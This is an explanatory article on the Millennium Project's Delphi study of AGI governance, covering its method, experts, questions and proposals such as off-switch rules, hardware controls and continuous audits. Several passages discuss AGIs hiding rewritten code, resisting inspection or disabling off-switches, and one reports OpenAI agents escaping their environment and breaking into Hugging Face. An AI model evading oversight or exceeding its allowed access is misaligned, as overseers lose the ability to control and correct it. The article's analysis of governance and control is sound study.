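# The Millennium Project's Real-Time Delphi on the governance of artificial general intelligence

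## The study in outline and the method behind it

In 2023 and 2024 the Millennium Project, a futures-research network in Washington, asked how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could deal with unfamiliar problems at least as well as people do. It first gathered the views of 55 prominent people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, on 22 open questions. It then drew up 41 possible rules and five models of global governance and put these to a much wider group online from 15 November to 31 December 2023. In total, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them gave at least one answer.

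The most popular rule forbids an AGI to prevent human intervention or to disable its own or another AGI's human-controlled off-switch. According to the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 75% of raters gave it a 9 or a 10, the top two marks. Participants were less enthusiastic about the institutions that might enforce such rules. Between 41% and 51% rated each of the five models high or very high for effectiveness. The highest-rated was a body in which governments, companies, universities and others would work alongside a set of narrow AI systems. The rules and the models were rated on different scales, so their percentages can't be compared exactly.

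### The organisation and its three phases

The Millennium Project grew out of a feasibility study that Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon started in 1992. It dates its founding to 1996 and counts the United Nations University and the Smithsonian Institution among its early partners. It now has 72 Nodes, which are national or regional groups of people and institutions. Glenn explained in *The Millennium Project and its Global Futures Intelligence System* that Nodes find participants, translate questionnaires and conduct interviews. They also recruited much of the panel for the AGI survey, so the network's contacts shaped who answered.

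Glenn is the project's chief executive. Gordon, a rocket engineer who became a consultant to the RAND Corporation, had helped make the survey method famous sixty years earlier. He died in early 2024 at 93. In *A great gentle Giant has left us*, Glenn (2024) wrote that Gordon had worked on the analysis of the AGI survey "to the end".

Two organisations funded the first phase: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, and the Dubai Future Foundation, a foresight body of the Dubai government. The list of 55 in the Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) includes Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, whom it identifies with the Future of Life Institute. Their inclusion is not evidence that the funder steered the study. When the first report came out, the project was still looking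 for money for the remaining work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Millennium Project launches the study. |
| August 2023 | It publishes Phase 1, on what the issues are: 55 people's views on 22 questions. |
| 15 November to 31 December 2023 | It runs Phase 2, on what to do about them: an online survey on 41 rules and five governance models. |
| April 2024 | It publishes the Phase 2 results. |
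| Afterwards | Five authors write Phase 3, on how things might turn out: scenarios that run to 2035. |

The numbers differ slightly between accounts. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later summary of all three phases, gives figures of 40 rules and 335 assessors for Phase 2. The number of assessors is close to the 338 people who signed in, about a third of whom answered nothing.

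### Narrow, general and super

The study divides AI into three classes. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes. The project counted as ANI both tools that diagnose cancer or drive a car and the generative AI of 2023, which already answered questions, wrote code and summarised reports. AGI is a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, with strategies similar to or better than a human's. Given an objective, it might query data sources, telephone people and rewrite its own code to gain an ability it lacks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals and acts beyond human control and understanding.

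A chatbot that can draft a contract and debug a program is hardly narrow in the ordinary sense, so it must count as ANI here mostly because it lacks autonomy and cannot change its own code. The Phase 1 definition of ASI is also a little unusual, since it describes ASI as AGI that has become independent of humans. The definition therefore assumes that ASI develops from AGI, and the project's reason for treating AGI separately depends on that assumption.

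The Millennium Project reasons that rules for AGI have to exist before AGI does. Governments and companies may each build AGIs, and these could keep rewriting their own code and interacting until superintelligences emerged that nobody controlled or had even noticed. By then it would be too late for rules. People may have no direct control over how ASI emerges, but they can still regulate how developers build AGI and how others license and use it. In 2023, most of the published principles on AI, from UN bodies, governments and business associations, dealt with ANI.

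The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) argues that work on AGI governance should start at once, despite the objection that early rules would stifle the technology. Some developers thought they could build AGI within ten years, and the project estimated that the world would also need about ten years to negotiate agreements, design a governance system and begin to put it in place.

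By April 2024 the project was citing many experts who expected AGI to be possible in three to five years. If the ten-year estimate for governance still held, the rules meant to precede AGI would arrive well after it. That makes an early start more urgent, but it also makes a full treaty system less likely to be ready in time, and it might favour simpler measures that governments can adopt quickly. One Phase 2 participant raised another weakness in the argument, which is that someone could develop AGI in secret, without a licence, and licensing would then have no influence on how that AGI led to ASI.

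### The Delphi method

For Phase 2 the project used a form of Delphi, a survey method in which panel members answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The method was developed at RAND, a research organisation in California that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts in the first experiment how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the seven were economists. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts.

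*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three problems with putting experts in a room together. The person who talks most has the most influence, though talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation serves the speakers' interests rather than helping to solve the problem. People also shift towards the majority view. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the influence of dominant talkers, and repeated rounds, with a summary from the organisers in between, cut out irrelevant talk. The organisers define the group's answer statistically, usually as the median (the middle answer when all are put in order), so every opinion counts towards the result and nobody has to give in to produce one.

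Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which made the method popular, shows how this worked in practice. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The respondents formed six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items and asked the panel how likely each was to arrive in each of several periods. From the answers, they calculated the year by which each respondent gave an item a 50% chance of having arrived.

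The panel's median date for the chemical control of hereditary defects was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. In the next round, panel members whose dates fell outside a stated period had to explain why. The median moved to 2000, and the middle half narrowed to 1989 to 2015. Gordon and Helmer cautioned that persuasion may account for only part of the shift, because they had also sharpened the wording of some questions between rounds and the panel's membership had changed.

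The same mechanism works for ratings. Suppose seven people rate a proposal that every AGI must keep a log of its use, from 1 (worthless) to 10 (essential). Their ratings are 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, so the median is 8 and the middle half runs from 6 to 9. The 3 comes from a privacy lawyer. Because her rating is outside the middle half, the organisers invite her to defend or reconsider it. She writes that a log would expose whatever users had confided to the system. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) treated inviting such respondents to defend or reconsider their answers as central to the technique.

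In the next round, everyone sees the median, the range and the lawyer's objection, without her name, along with another member's suggestion that the log stay sealed unless there is an accident. The lawyer accepts a sealed log and raises her rating from 3 to 6. A member who gave a 9 without thinking about privacy lowers it to 8. The ratings are now 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is still 8, but the middle half has narrowed to 6–8 and the proposal has improved.

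But the share of 9s and 10s has dropped from two in seven to one in seven. This top-rating share is the only statistic that the Millennium Project published for its 41 rules, and it can halve while the middle of the panel stays exactly where it was. (The project's version, the Real-Time Delphi, also does without rounds: the questionnaire stays open online and participants come back to revise.)

Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converge during a Delphi, mostly between the first and second rounds. To test whether the answers also become more accurate, Dalkey's team at RAND asked students questions with answers that the team could look up, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Anonymous feedback made the group's answer more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. In one comparison using 20 questions,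 the questionnaire groups came closer to the truth on 13 and the discussion groups on 7, a difference that Dalkey admitted was not statistically significant on its own. Perhaps more telling, groups that answered a second time without any feedback did not improve, which suggests that the students needed to see the others' answers, not just think again.

### Forecasts and policy judgements

All of that evidence comes from questions with a right answer, and a forecast eventually has one too. In *The Delphi Method*, the Delphi chapter of the Millennium Project's own methods handbook, Gordon (2016) looked back at the 1964 forecasts. He counted oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation among the successes, and controlled thermonuclear power and a manned landing on Mars among the big misses. With enough such forecasts, one can learn when to trust a panel. In *Comparison of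 Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) tested whether the spread of a group's answers was related to their accuracy, and found a stronger relationship for short-range predictions than for almanac facts.

The whole study is, for practical purposes, a policy Delphi. Gordon's handbook chapter separates questions about what will happen, what ought to happen and how to bring it about, and adds that each may need a different kind of expert. The 41 rules are about what ought to happen and by what means, and no later event will show whether, for example, a UN agency should have had access to an AGI's code. The five governance models do involve prediction, because participants were asked how effective each would be. But a prediction could be checked only if someone built that institution, and the result would not show how well the other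 four would have worked.

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970. According to Vicente Oliva (2026), whose *The art in policy Delphi practice* reviews more than a hundred such exercises, Turoff changed the goal from reaching consensus to finding the different positions that people hold. Gordon's chapter includes a model policy Delphi on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. About ten experts write short essays in reply to an open question, the staff turn these into a list of measures, and a larger panel rates each measure from 1 to 10 and gives reasons for extreme ratings. The AGI study follows the same plan on a larger scale, with the 55 in place of the ten essayists.

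Dalkey thought that evidence could count against a group's answers even when nobody can score them. The prevailing view in 1969 was that value judgements are not true or false in any clear sense, but he argued that a group with a real judgement to offer should still show certain signs. Its ratings should cluster rather than spread evenly across the scale or pile up at both ends. They should converge when members see one another's answers, and a second, similar group should give much the same ratings. He also mentioned some evidence that people who are stating purely personal values hardly converge at all.

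These tests are all hard to apply to the 41 rules. If half the raters gave a rule 9 or 10, the top-rating share is the same whether the other half gave it 8 or 1. The project published no earlier ratings to compare with the final ones, and it had only one panel.

Some critics would reject the numbers entirely. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and allowed it at most some value as an informal aid to thinking. Given Dalkey's experiments, that is harsh on the forecasting studies, but it is fairly close to what the method's defenders say about policy Delphis. Gordon wrote that a Delphi's value lies in the ideas it produces, including those on which the panel disagrees, and that its results are "the synthesis of opinion of the particular group, no more, no less". Another panel might answer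 differently, so the 75% for the off-switch rule describes the people who rated it and is not an estimate of what AI experts, diplomats or the public in general would say.

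## How the 22 questions were written and the 55 experts chosen

The study started in December 2022 with two small sums of money. One was an unsolicited grant from the Future of Life Institute, according to the Millennium Project's *First steps for Artificial General Intelligence governance study have begun* (2022). The other was a fee Glenn brought in through the Austrian Institute of Technology for writing a paper on AGI for the European Commission, which was planning the next stage of Horizon, the EU's research programme.

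*Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023) lists 13 questions that would have to be addressed before countries and companies could agree on rules for AGI. More than half of the Phase 1 questions come from this paper. Glenn submitted it to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments were then preparing.

### From 13 questions to 22

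Eleven of the 13 questions reappear in some form among the 22. A few hardly changed, such as those on cooperating during an arms race and on stopping treaties from concentrating power. Others changed enough to affect what a respondent could say. The table shows four of these, shortened.

| Subject | Glenn's paper | Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | How to develop and enforce standards for auditing AGI? | Assuming that audits have to be continuous, how to address "audit values"? (Question 17) |
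| Trials | Should there first be a trial of governance on one subject, such as health or climate change? | What trials could inform the text of an AGI agreement? (Question 12) |
| Values | Which combination or hierarchy of values would be most acceptable as a basis for treaties? | Which extra values does AGI need? (Question 4) If treaties need a hierarchy, what comes first? (Question 5) |
| Rights | Should AGI have rights, and if so, which ones? | Should future AGIs have rights? (Question 10) |

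The new version of the values question is better because it no longer assumes that treaties need a ranking. The trials question got worse. Someone who thought a trial on climate policy would teach us little about AGI could have said no to Glenn's version, but the later one asks that person to design a trial. The rights question lost its second half, which is a little odd in a study looking for issues, since "which ones?" would have produced a list.

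Two of Glenn's questions were dropped. He had asked how officials of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would design those bodies if they were starting today, and how far leading figures in AGI agreed about the framing of the governance issues. No single interviewee could have answered the second question, though the study as a whole might have addressed it.

Ten of the 22 questions do not derive directly from Glenn's list. They include questions about how AGI might come about, what harm attempts to govern it might do, and what else the project should have asked. Two others, on quantum computing and on the "initial conditions" for AGI, cover subjects Glenn had discussed elsewhere in the paper. He used "initial conditions" to mean the values and safeguards that an AGI has from the start, which he thought would decide whether a later superintelligence was good for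 people.

The Millennium Project says its AGI steering committee wrote the 22 questions after reviewing articles, conference proceedings and online sources. The committee is presumably the nine-person "AGI Team" listed at the back of the Phase 1 report. The team included Glenn, Gordon, the project's research director, and people from the project's Nodes in Venezuela, China, Bulgaria and the UK. The other two members were Paul Werbos, a retired programme director at the US National Science Foundation, and Amara Angelica, an editor at SingularityNET, a company that connects many developers' AI programs in one network.

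Werbos was also one of the 55 experts. Ben Goertzel, the chief executive of SingularityNET, answered 21 of the 22 questions, more than anyone else. The project was partly consulting people already connected to it, which would be a serious problem in an opinion poll but matters less when the aim is to gather ideas.

### Four groups of questions

The committee sorted the first 21 questions into four groups and used the last to ask what it had missed. Respondents answered only the questions they wanted to, and far more of them answered questions about the future of AI than about how to enforce a treaty.

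| Group | Questions | Subjects | People quoted per question (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1–3 | Paths to AGI, what could go wrong, initial conditions | 27 |
| Values | 4–6 | Which values, in what order, and how to align AI with them | 13 |
| Governance | 7–14 | Cooperation, possible models, risks of regulation, rights | 9 |
| Control | 15–21 | Enforcement, crime, audits, arms races | 7 |

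The report contains answers from 31 people to Question 1, five to the question on continuous audits, and four to Question 14, which asked where the best work on AGI governance was being done. In total it has roughly 250 answers, out of a possible 1,210 if all 55 experts had answered all 22 questions.

Four people supplied about 30% of the answers: Goertzel, David Kelley of the AGI Lab, Juan Del Ser of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, and an anonymous specialist in existential risk who had retired from the OECD. After Question 7, the report quotes nobody who was then working at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta. So the famous experts appear mostly in the early questions, on timelines and dangers, and a much smaller group wrote most of the material on governance and control, the part closest to the rules and institutions of Phase 2.

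### The 55

The project wrote that the steering committee had identified the 55 "experts and thought leaders". It never published a rule for choosing them, and it did not say how many people it approached or how many refused.

The list is strong on people who build AI. Four of the 55 are from OpenAI, including Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, and two are founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. The list also includes well-known researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Judea Pearl, and people known mainly for warning about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two UN officials are Irakli Beridze, who ran the AI centre of the UN's crime research institute, and Lambert Hogenhout, who was in charge of data and emerging technologies at the Secretariat.

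Six respondents are anonymous. Three are at Chinese institutions, two are at Russian ones, and the sixth is the former OECD specialist. China also has three named respondents, but the two anonymous ones are Russia's only respondents. Anonymity may have made them franker, but readers know only each person's institution and can't judge whether that person works on AI.

The rest are a mixed group, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the podcast host Lex Fridman, a Stanford PhD student and the science-fiction author Karl Schroeder. In its slides for a planning meeting in Dubai in November 2023, the Millennium Project (2023) put the word "Experts" in quotation marks, which seems fair, though a novelist may be quite good at thinking of ways a rule could fail. The more serious gap is that none of the listed institutions is in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan, although the study was about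 rules for the whole world.

### Interviews, letters and podcasts

The project interviewed some people, received written replies from others, and took passages from what the rest had already put online. The Dubai slides give rough figures of 25 people interviewed and another 30 "documented". They give no separate figure for written replies, which are presumably included in the 25.

The next slide lists all 55 names under the heading "Given 22 Questions". The two descriptions can't both be right, because a person whom the project documented from a podcast received no questions. The editors found something the person had said, decided which question it answered and printed it under that question.

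In a few places the report shows where such passages came from. The list of names has Altman as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". The entry for Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, under the question about paths to AGI, comes from a paper on GPT-4 that he co-wrote. One of Yudkowsky's entries is a reply to Yann LeCun of Meta, who had compared controlling a superintelligence to corporate law. Most people's entries have no label, so readers have to guess whether they were answering the Millennium Project or someone else. Sundar Pichai of Google is on the list of 55, but the report contains nothing by him.

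The people who received questions may not all have received the same ones. Questions 3, 8, 12 and 15 are worded differently above the answers than in the report's appendix. Question 15, for example, is about the powers needed to enforce a "UN Convention on AGI" in one place and an "international AGI treaty" in the other. In the Dubai slides it is about a "UN Agency", which is an organisation rather than an agreement between states.

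Some answers fit the older wordings better. Vint Cerf of Google replied to Question 3 that rules or guardrails might be clearer than initial conditions. His remark makes sense as a criticism of the appendix version, which mentions only initial conditions. The version printed above his answer already includes "rules, guardrails", so the editors seem to have revised the question after people had replied.

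Yudong Yang of Alibaba seems to have worked from something even older. Under Question 15, on enforcing a UN convention, he explains how a regulator should set audit standards, and under Question 12 he discusses whether trials on "specific focus areas" would be enough. Glenn had asked both questions in his paper. Yang's answers are still useful as ideas, but it would be a mistake to count how many people agreed by comparing the answers under one heading.

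Later accounts have often blurred the difference between the experts who were consulted and those whose published remarks were used. The Millennium Project's own page accurately says that it "collected the views" of 55 leaders. But *Jumpstarting International AGI Governance*, an article from Emerj, the research firm of Daniel Faggella, who was himself one of the 55, calls the exercise an "expert survey" with questions "directed towards 55 AGI experts". If the slides are right, the project consulted about 25 people and added published remarks by about 30 more, so neither that description nor a sentence such as "55 experts were asked how to govern AGI" is accurate.

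The people whose names draw the most attention contributed very little. *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), the Millennium Project's press release for the report, highlighted Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Altman appears under two questions, Gates under one and Musk under three. Two years later, the publicity for Glenn's book on the study, reproduced in SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), still named all three, this time as having given "input".

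Others have treated the collected statements as a shared conclusion. In Finland, the futurist Osmo Kuusi drafted an initiative for the project's Helsinki Node, addressed to the foreign ministry and through it to the UN. According to FFRC (2023), a futures research centre in Turku, the initiative called a UN agency for AGI "highly important" on the basis of the experts' statements. There may well be good reasons for such an agency, but Kelley wanted no regulation of AI and an anonymous Russian respondent thought serious global cooperation impossible, so anyone who cites "the experts" in favour is citing only some of them.

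### ChatGPT's two answers

The report also contains ChatGPT's answers to Question 19, on correcting unforeseen behaviour, and Question 21, on preventing an arms race. The project did not count ChatGPT among the 55 experts, but it printed the answers in the same format as those of Goertzel and Geoffrey Hinton.

Glenn had already put questions to ChatGPT in an appendix to the version of the paper that went to the UN, asking it the first of his 13 questions and then two more. He had just described ChatGPT as an example of the grey area between narrow and general AI, and the appendix showed readers what it could do. ChatGPT's answers in Phase 1 have no such introduction, and a reader could easily take them for one more opinion.

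ChatGPT's answer to Question 19 included a proposal for a "pause command" with which an AGI would trace how, by whom and when a harmful decision was made, so that people could patch the fault. It also included a warning that the patches might build up and create anomalies of their own. Glenn had made the same proposal in February, with the same warning and in nearly the same words. Perhaps someone pasted his text into the prompt, or perhaps he had got the idea from ChatGPT in the first place. Either way, the two passages count as one source, so their agreement is not evidence that the idea is good.

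### Questions that contain an answer

Question 17 assumes that audits of AGI would have to be continuous, as Glenn had argued in his paper. An AGI can rewrite its own code. If an inspector certified one on Monday, on Tuesday it could change the part that decides when to ask a human for permission, and the certificate would no longer describe the program that was running. An annual check, like a financial audit, would therefore be useless, so Glenn concluded that the auditing software must be connected to the AGI and evolve along with it.

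This argument is reasonable, but a regulator could instead forbid a certified system to change its own code, or require a new certificate for every change. These options are easy to miss because the study's definition of AGI includes the ability to edit its own code, and Question 17 is then worded as if continuous auditing were settled. Only five people responded, so hardly anyone tested this assumption before it went on to Phase 2.

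Glenn asked harder questions about audits later in the paper. He wondered whether anyone could inspect an AGI that resisted inspection and kept hiding its rewritten code, and whether an algorithm could be kept from knowing how its evaluators judged it. He also asked whether off-switches for AGI are possible at all. None of these became one of the 22 questions, which is a pity because Phase 2 participants had to rate the off-switch rule without Phase 1 findings on whether such a switch would work.

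Several other questions make similar assumptions. Question 15 assumes a treaty or convention, and Question 13 assumes that treaties can prevent the concentration of power. Question 19 assumes that an AGI has a utility function, a score that it tries to maximize. The committee was more careful with Question 6, which asks how to achieve alignment but also what to do if alignment is impossible, and with Question 9, which invites people to say that governance could backfire.

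### Why open questions were still a sensible choice

Because respondents wrote or spoke freely, they could reject a question's premise, and some did. Kelley called Question 19 "nonsensical", saying his own systems had no utility function. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, dismissed the concept of alignment in Question 6 and wanted to talk about objectives instead. In response to Question 17, Francesca Rossi of IBM argued that auditors should look at how people use an AI system rather than at the technology. If respondents had answered on a scale from 1 to 10, all three objections would have been recorded as low marks or blanks.

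The stated purpose of Phase 1 was to find unresolved questions for a larger panel to assess in the Real-Time Delphi. It therefore matters little that the 55 experts were unrepresentative or that some of them were talking to a podcast host, because a concern such as criminals stealing an AGI is just as valid if only one person raises it.

The risk in such a collection is that something is missing. An unrepresentative group may overlook a problem that is obvious in Lagos or Delhi, and a leading question may keep a good alternative from coming up. The larger Phase 2 panel could correct some of these omissions in its comments, but it could rate only the items the project gave it.

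## What the 55 said about governing AGI

Several of the 55 wanted an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, but they had different jobs in mind for it. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, worried that 193 governments, many with little expertise, would each write their own rules and make companies train their models to fit. The agency he describes in the Millennium Project's Phase 1 report would set standards and build tools against cybercrime and disinformation, and he doesn't mention inspections. Yudong Yang of Alibaba wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise an agency that would regulate the use of AGI in weapons. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said something like the IAEA "would be a start", because he expected governments would eventually have to regulate computer chips as well.

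Sam Altman wants such an agency too. In Phase 1 he hoped for a global conversation about how to govern AI but didn't mention an agency. In February 2026, according to Just Security's *A digital world map*, he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI that could respond quickly to changing circumstances.

Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat thought an agency could do some good but would have a harder job than the IAEA, for three reasons. Atomic bombs already existed when governments set up the IAEA, whereas nobody knew what AI would be able to do in five or ten years. The difference between a power station and a bomb is fairly clear, but many uses of AI trouble some people and not others, so countries will struggle to agree on what to forbid. Military use may also not be the main danger, in which case the agency would face a problem that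 nobody has properly defined.

He also said that dangerous AI would be harder for inspectors to detect than a bomb, which needs rare materials and specialised equipment. AI researchers publish their methods, developers give away models, and many people can get suitable hardware, so someone could build a dangerous system more or less unnoticed.

### Chips that refuse to run unsafe code

Russell's proposal addresses this difficulty. He wanted computer hardware that runs only code that is "certifiably safe". A developer would presumably need a certificate for each program, and the chip would check it before running the program, much as many phones block apps without an approved signature. Inspectors would then not have to find every secret project, since an uncertified AGI would have nothing to run on. They would still have to worry about older chips and any country that made its own.

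The certificate is the harder part. In answer to the question on initial conditions, Russell said developers must be able to prove that an AI's safety properties will stay in place as it evolves. Such a proof would still hold after the AGI had rewritten its own code, so it would solve the problem that led Glenn to continuous audits. If the proofs are too difficult, Russell would allow only kinds of AI for which they are possible, a rule that would have banned every chatbot on the market in 2023. His example of an allowed system was one that answers yes or no and reasons by sound logical or probabilistic steps.

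Four other people proposed controlling AI through hardware. The novelist Karl Schroeder saw no credible way to control AI through software and wanted every AI computer to contain an unalterable chip that adds fixed goals to the AI's own. The Stanford PhD student Gabriel Mukobi wanted regulators to track graphics chips and the machines that make chips. Jaan Tallinn favoured a limit on the number of operations a developer may use on a "black box" AI, since an auditor can measure that number. Max Tegmark suggested starting by controlling computing power. The five proposals appear under five different questions, so a reader going through the report in order could easily miss how much they have in common.

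All of them would work much better if AGI needed a lot of specialised hardware. The retired OECD specialist said that if developers can reach AGI only by building much larger models, governments need to deal with a few big AI companies, cloud providers and chipmakers. But if developers can do it by improving algorithms or connecting models of about GPT-4's size, governments would have to police a very large number of people.

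Ben Goertzel argued in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) that nobody can verify a pause in AI development unless the most advanced work takes place in large data centres that others can watch. His own system, Hyperon, is meant to run on networks of ordinary computers. If it produces AGI, the hardware proposals lose most of their force, but he admits that it may not.

### Trust as a condition

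Irakli Beridze, of the UN's crime research institute, mentioned trust in four of his answers. He thought no country would rely on a treaty until every country trusted its enforcement, so the treaty must create its own means of verification.

Under his plan, one or more countries would propose negotiations at the UN. All the major AGI countries would take part, and so would the companies, as the chemical industry did in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would set up a new organisation to certify auditing firms and their software. A government could then accept an auditor's report on a rival's AGI without having to rely on the rival's own claims.

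Beridze recommended studying the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though he thought they all had major drawbacks as models for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no formal verification system. He didn't say what an auditor would measure. More recently, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

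The OECD specialist also wanted confidence that nobody could cheat, but would have started with the United States governing AI at home. The United States would then reach an agreement with China, and later bring in other countries as they became capable of building advanced AI. A universal treaty would come last. This seems more realistic than Beridze's order, given how slowly UN negotiations move, but most countries would join a system they'd had no part in designing.

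Russell argued that governments have a reason to cooperate, since nobody gains by building an unsafe AGI first if it endangers everyone. An anonymous respondent at the Russian Academy of Sciences didn't believe governments would act on that. The respondent wrote that the United States and China would do anything to keep the lead, and that other countries would form coalitions only to counter one another. Even a leader who accepts Russell's argument has a reason to keep racing if the rival may not.

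Events since then have mostly fit the Russian respondent's view. The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Russell was still calling on governments to stop the race, and that he called their failure to do so "a total dereliction of duty". By September the AI companies themselves were asking for a slowdown. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury replied that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

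The same respondent had predicted several regional approaches instead of a global one. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes how China and 28 other countries created a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, while the United States continued with executive action and company plans and no treaty. The 29-country group is larger than a region but far from the single system Beridze had in mind.

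### Invasion or a police state

The OECD specialist made the most drastic proposal in the report, writing that enforcing a UN convention would require "ultimate and absolute enforcement powers", including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders if it was about to build a "doomsday device".

Most international agreements still work if some countries cheat. If a country misses its climate target, the others can complain and try again. But the specialist believed that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so an agency that stopped 99 attempts out of 100 would still have failed. The specialist didn't think even the safety records of airlines, nuclear power stations and the most secure biological laboratories were good enough, since they all have occasional accidents.

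The specialist thought the greatest risk in governing AGI was that someone would take over the governance system and use it for other purposes. To reduce that risk, the agency would deal only with the danger of extinction and leave all other questions about AI to national governments. But if the only choice were between a global surveillance dictatorship and extinction, the specialist considered the dictatorship "arguably preferable".

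Even on those terms, the right to invade could be used mainly against small countries, which were not the main worry. The countries closest to AGI were the United States and China, and invading either could start a nuclear war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent ten years trying to work out how to align AI and given up, said that "we should stop". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a later talk that draws on research from his institute, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. Possible measures against violators include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure, which stop well short of replacing a government.

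Goertzel also answered the question about enforcement. He said that controlling AGI everywhere would take "1984-style fascist enforcement", because AGI runs on computers and will need fewer of them as the technology improves. He and the specialist never debated each other, but both thought that a reliable global ban would require something close to a police state. The specialist would accept that to prevent extinction, while Goertzel thought it was a horrible idea that would fail anyway, since governments would sign the treaties and then ignore them.

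Goertzel wanted people to build AGI on decentralised networks that no government or company controls, the way volunteers and companies around the world built Linux. He admitted that criminals would use such a network too, but hoped that good users would outnumber them. This is a weak answer to anyone who thinks a single bad AGI could cause a catastrophe, far beyond the limited damage a criminal can do with a Linux computer.

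Schroeder and the alignment consultant David Shapiro made a better argument, that the world doesn't need every AGI to be good, only enough good ones to identify the bad ones and work together against them. That might well be right if defending against a hostile AGI is about as easy as attacking with one, but nobody in Phase 1 gave evidence either way.

Goertzel has since become more careful about decentralisation. In his 2026 essay, he writes that it isn't automatically safe, since it prevents some kinds of failure and allows others, and that he doesn't want an uncoordinated free-for-all either. His company builds decentralised networks, so he has a commercial interest in decentralisation, but that doesn't make him wrong about how hard it is to police ordinary computers.

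### What an auditor should look at

Francesca Rossi, who wanted auditors to look at how people use AI, distinguished between a model and the systems that companies build from it. One language model might suggest recipes in one product and sort job applications in another, and she thought the auditor should concentrate on the job applications. The developer would still have to tell those companies how it made the model, as IBM does in its fact sheets. Rossi worried most that restrictions on research would slow work on safety, including work on how to give AI the right values.

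A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case against judging AI by its capabilities before release. It notes that all humans are capable of crime, but we don't lock everyone up as a precaution.

This approach suits narrow AI, whose purpose an auditor can look up. But an AGI would deal with new problems on its own, so an auditor may not be able to find out its uses in advance. An AGI could also do harm before anyone puts it to an approved use. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI had then paused parts of its development work. An audit of approved uses would probably not have prevented that. Yoshua Bengio's answer in Phase 1 covers such cases better, since he wanted independent audits and the power to prohibit both the development and the release of systems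 that were too dangerous.

Goertzel thought continuous audits were practical. He called them "not an incredibly hard technical problem" and said another of his companies, TrueAGI, was working on them. He thought auditors could follow an AGI as it changed, even though he thought governments couldn't control AGI. The two views are consistent because an audit is much easier when the owner wants it. A company that sells AGI to banks will happily install auditing software, but someone running an illegal AGI on rented computers won't, and the software wouldn't help anyone find that person.

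The respondent at the Russian Academy of Sciences thought existing tests of machine-learning models would be enough, with independent centres around the world carrying them out. These tests check for bias, errors and sudden changes in a model's data or output. They are useful when a model makes mistakes but less useful when it hides what it is doing.

The question was how to address "audit values". Beridze said who should certify the auditors, Goertzel and the Russian respondent said auditing was feasible, Rossi discussed uses instead, and David Kelley said AGIs should develop their own values. None of them said which values an auditor should check.

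### Ignorant regulators and rules that protect the leader

Pedro Domingos thought that attempts to govern AI would do more harm than good. He argued that policymakers don't understand the technology and listen to people who feel threatened by it instead of the people who make it. He gave the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example. He also believed that the most dangerous AI is the kind that makes consequential decisions badly, so making AI more intelligent would make it safer.

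Marcus also complained that governments lack expertise, but he concluded that they should pool what they have in one global organisation. That seems a more natural response than leaving the subject to the industry, which has its own interests.

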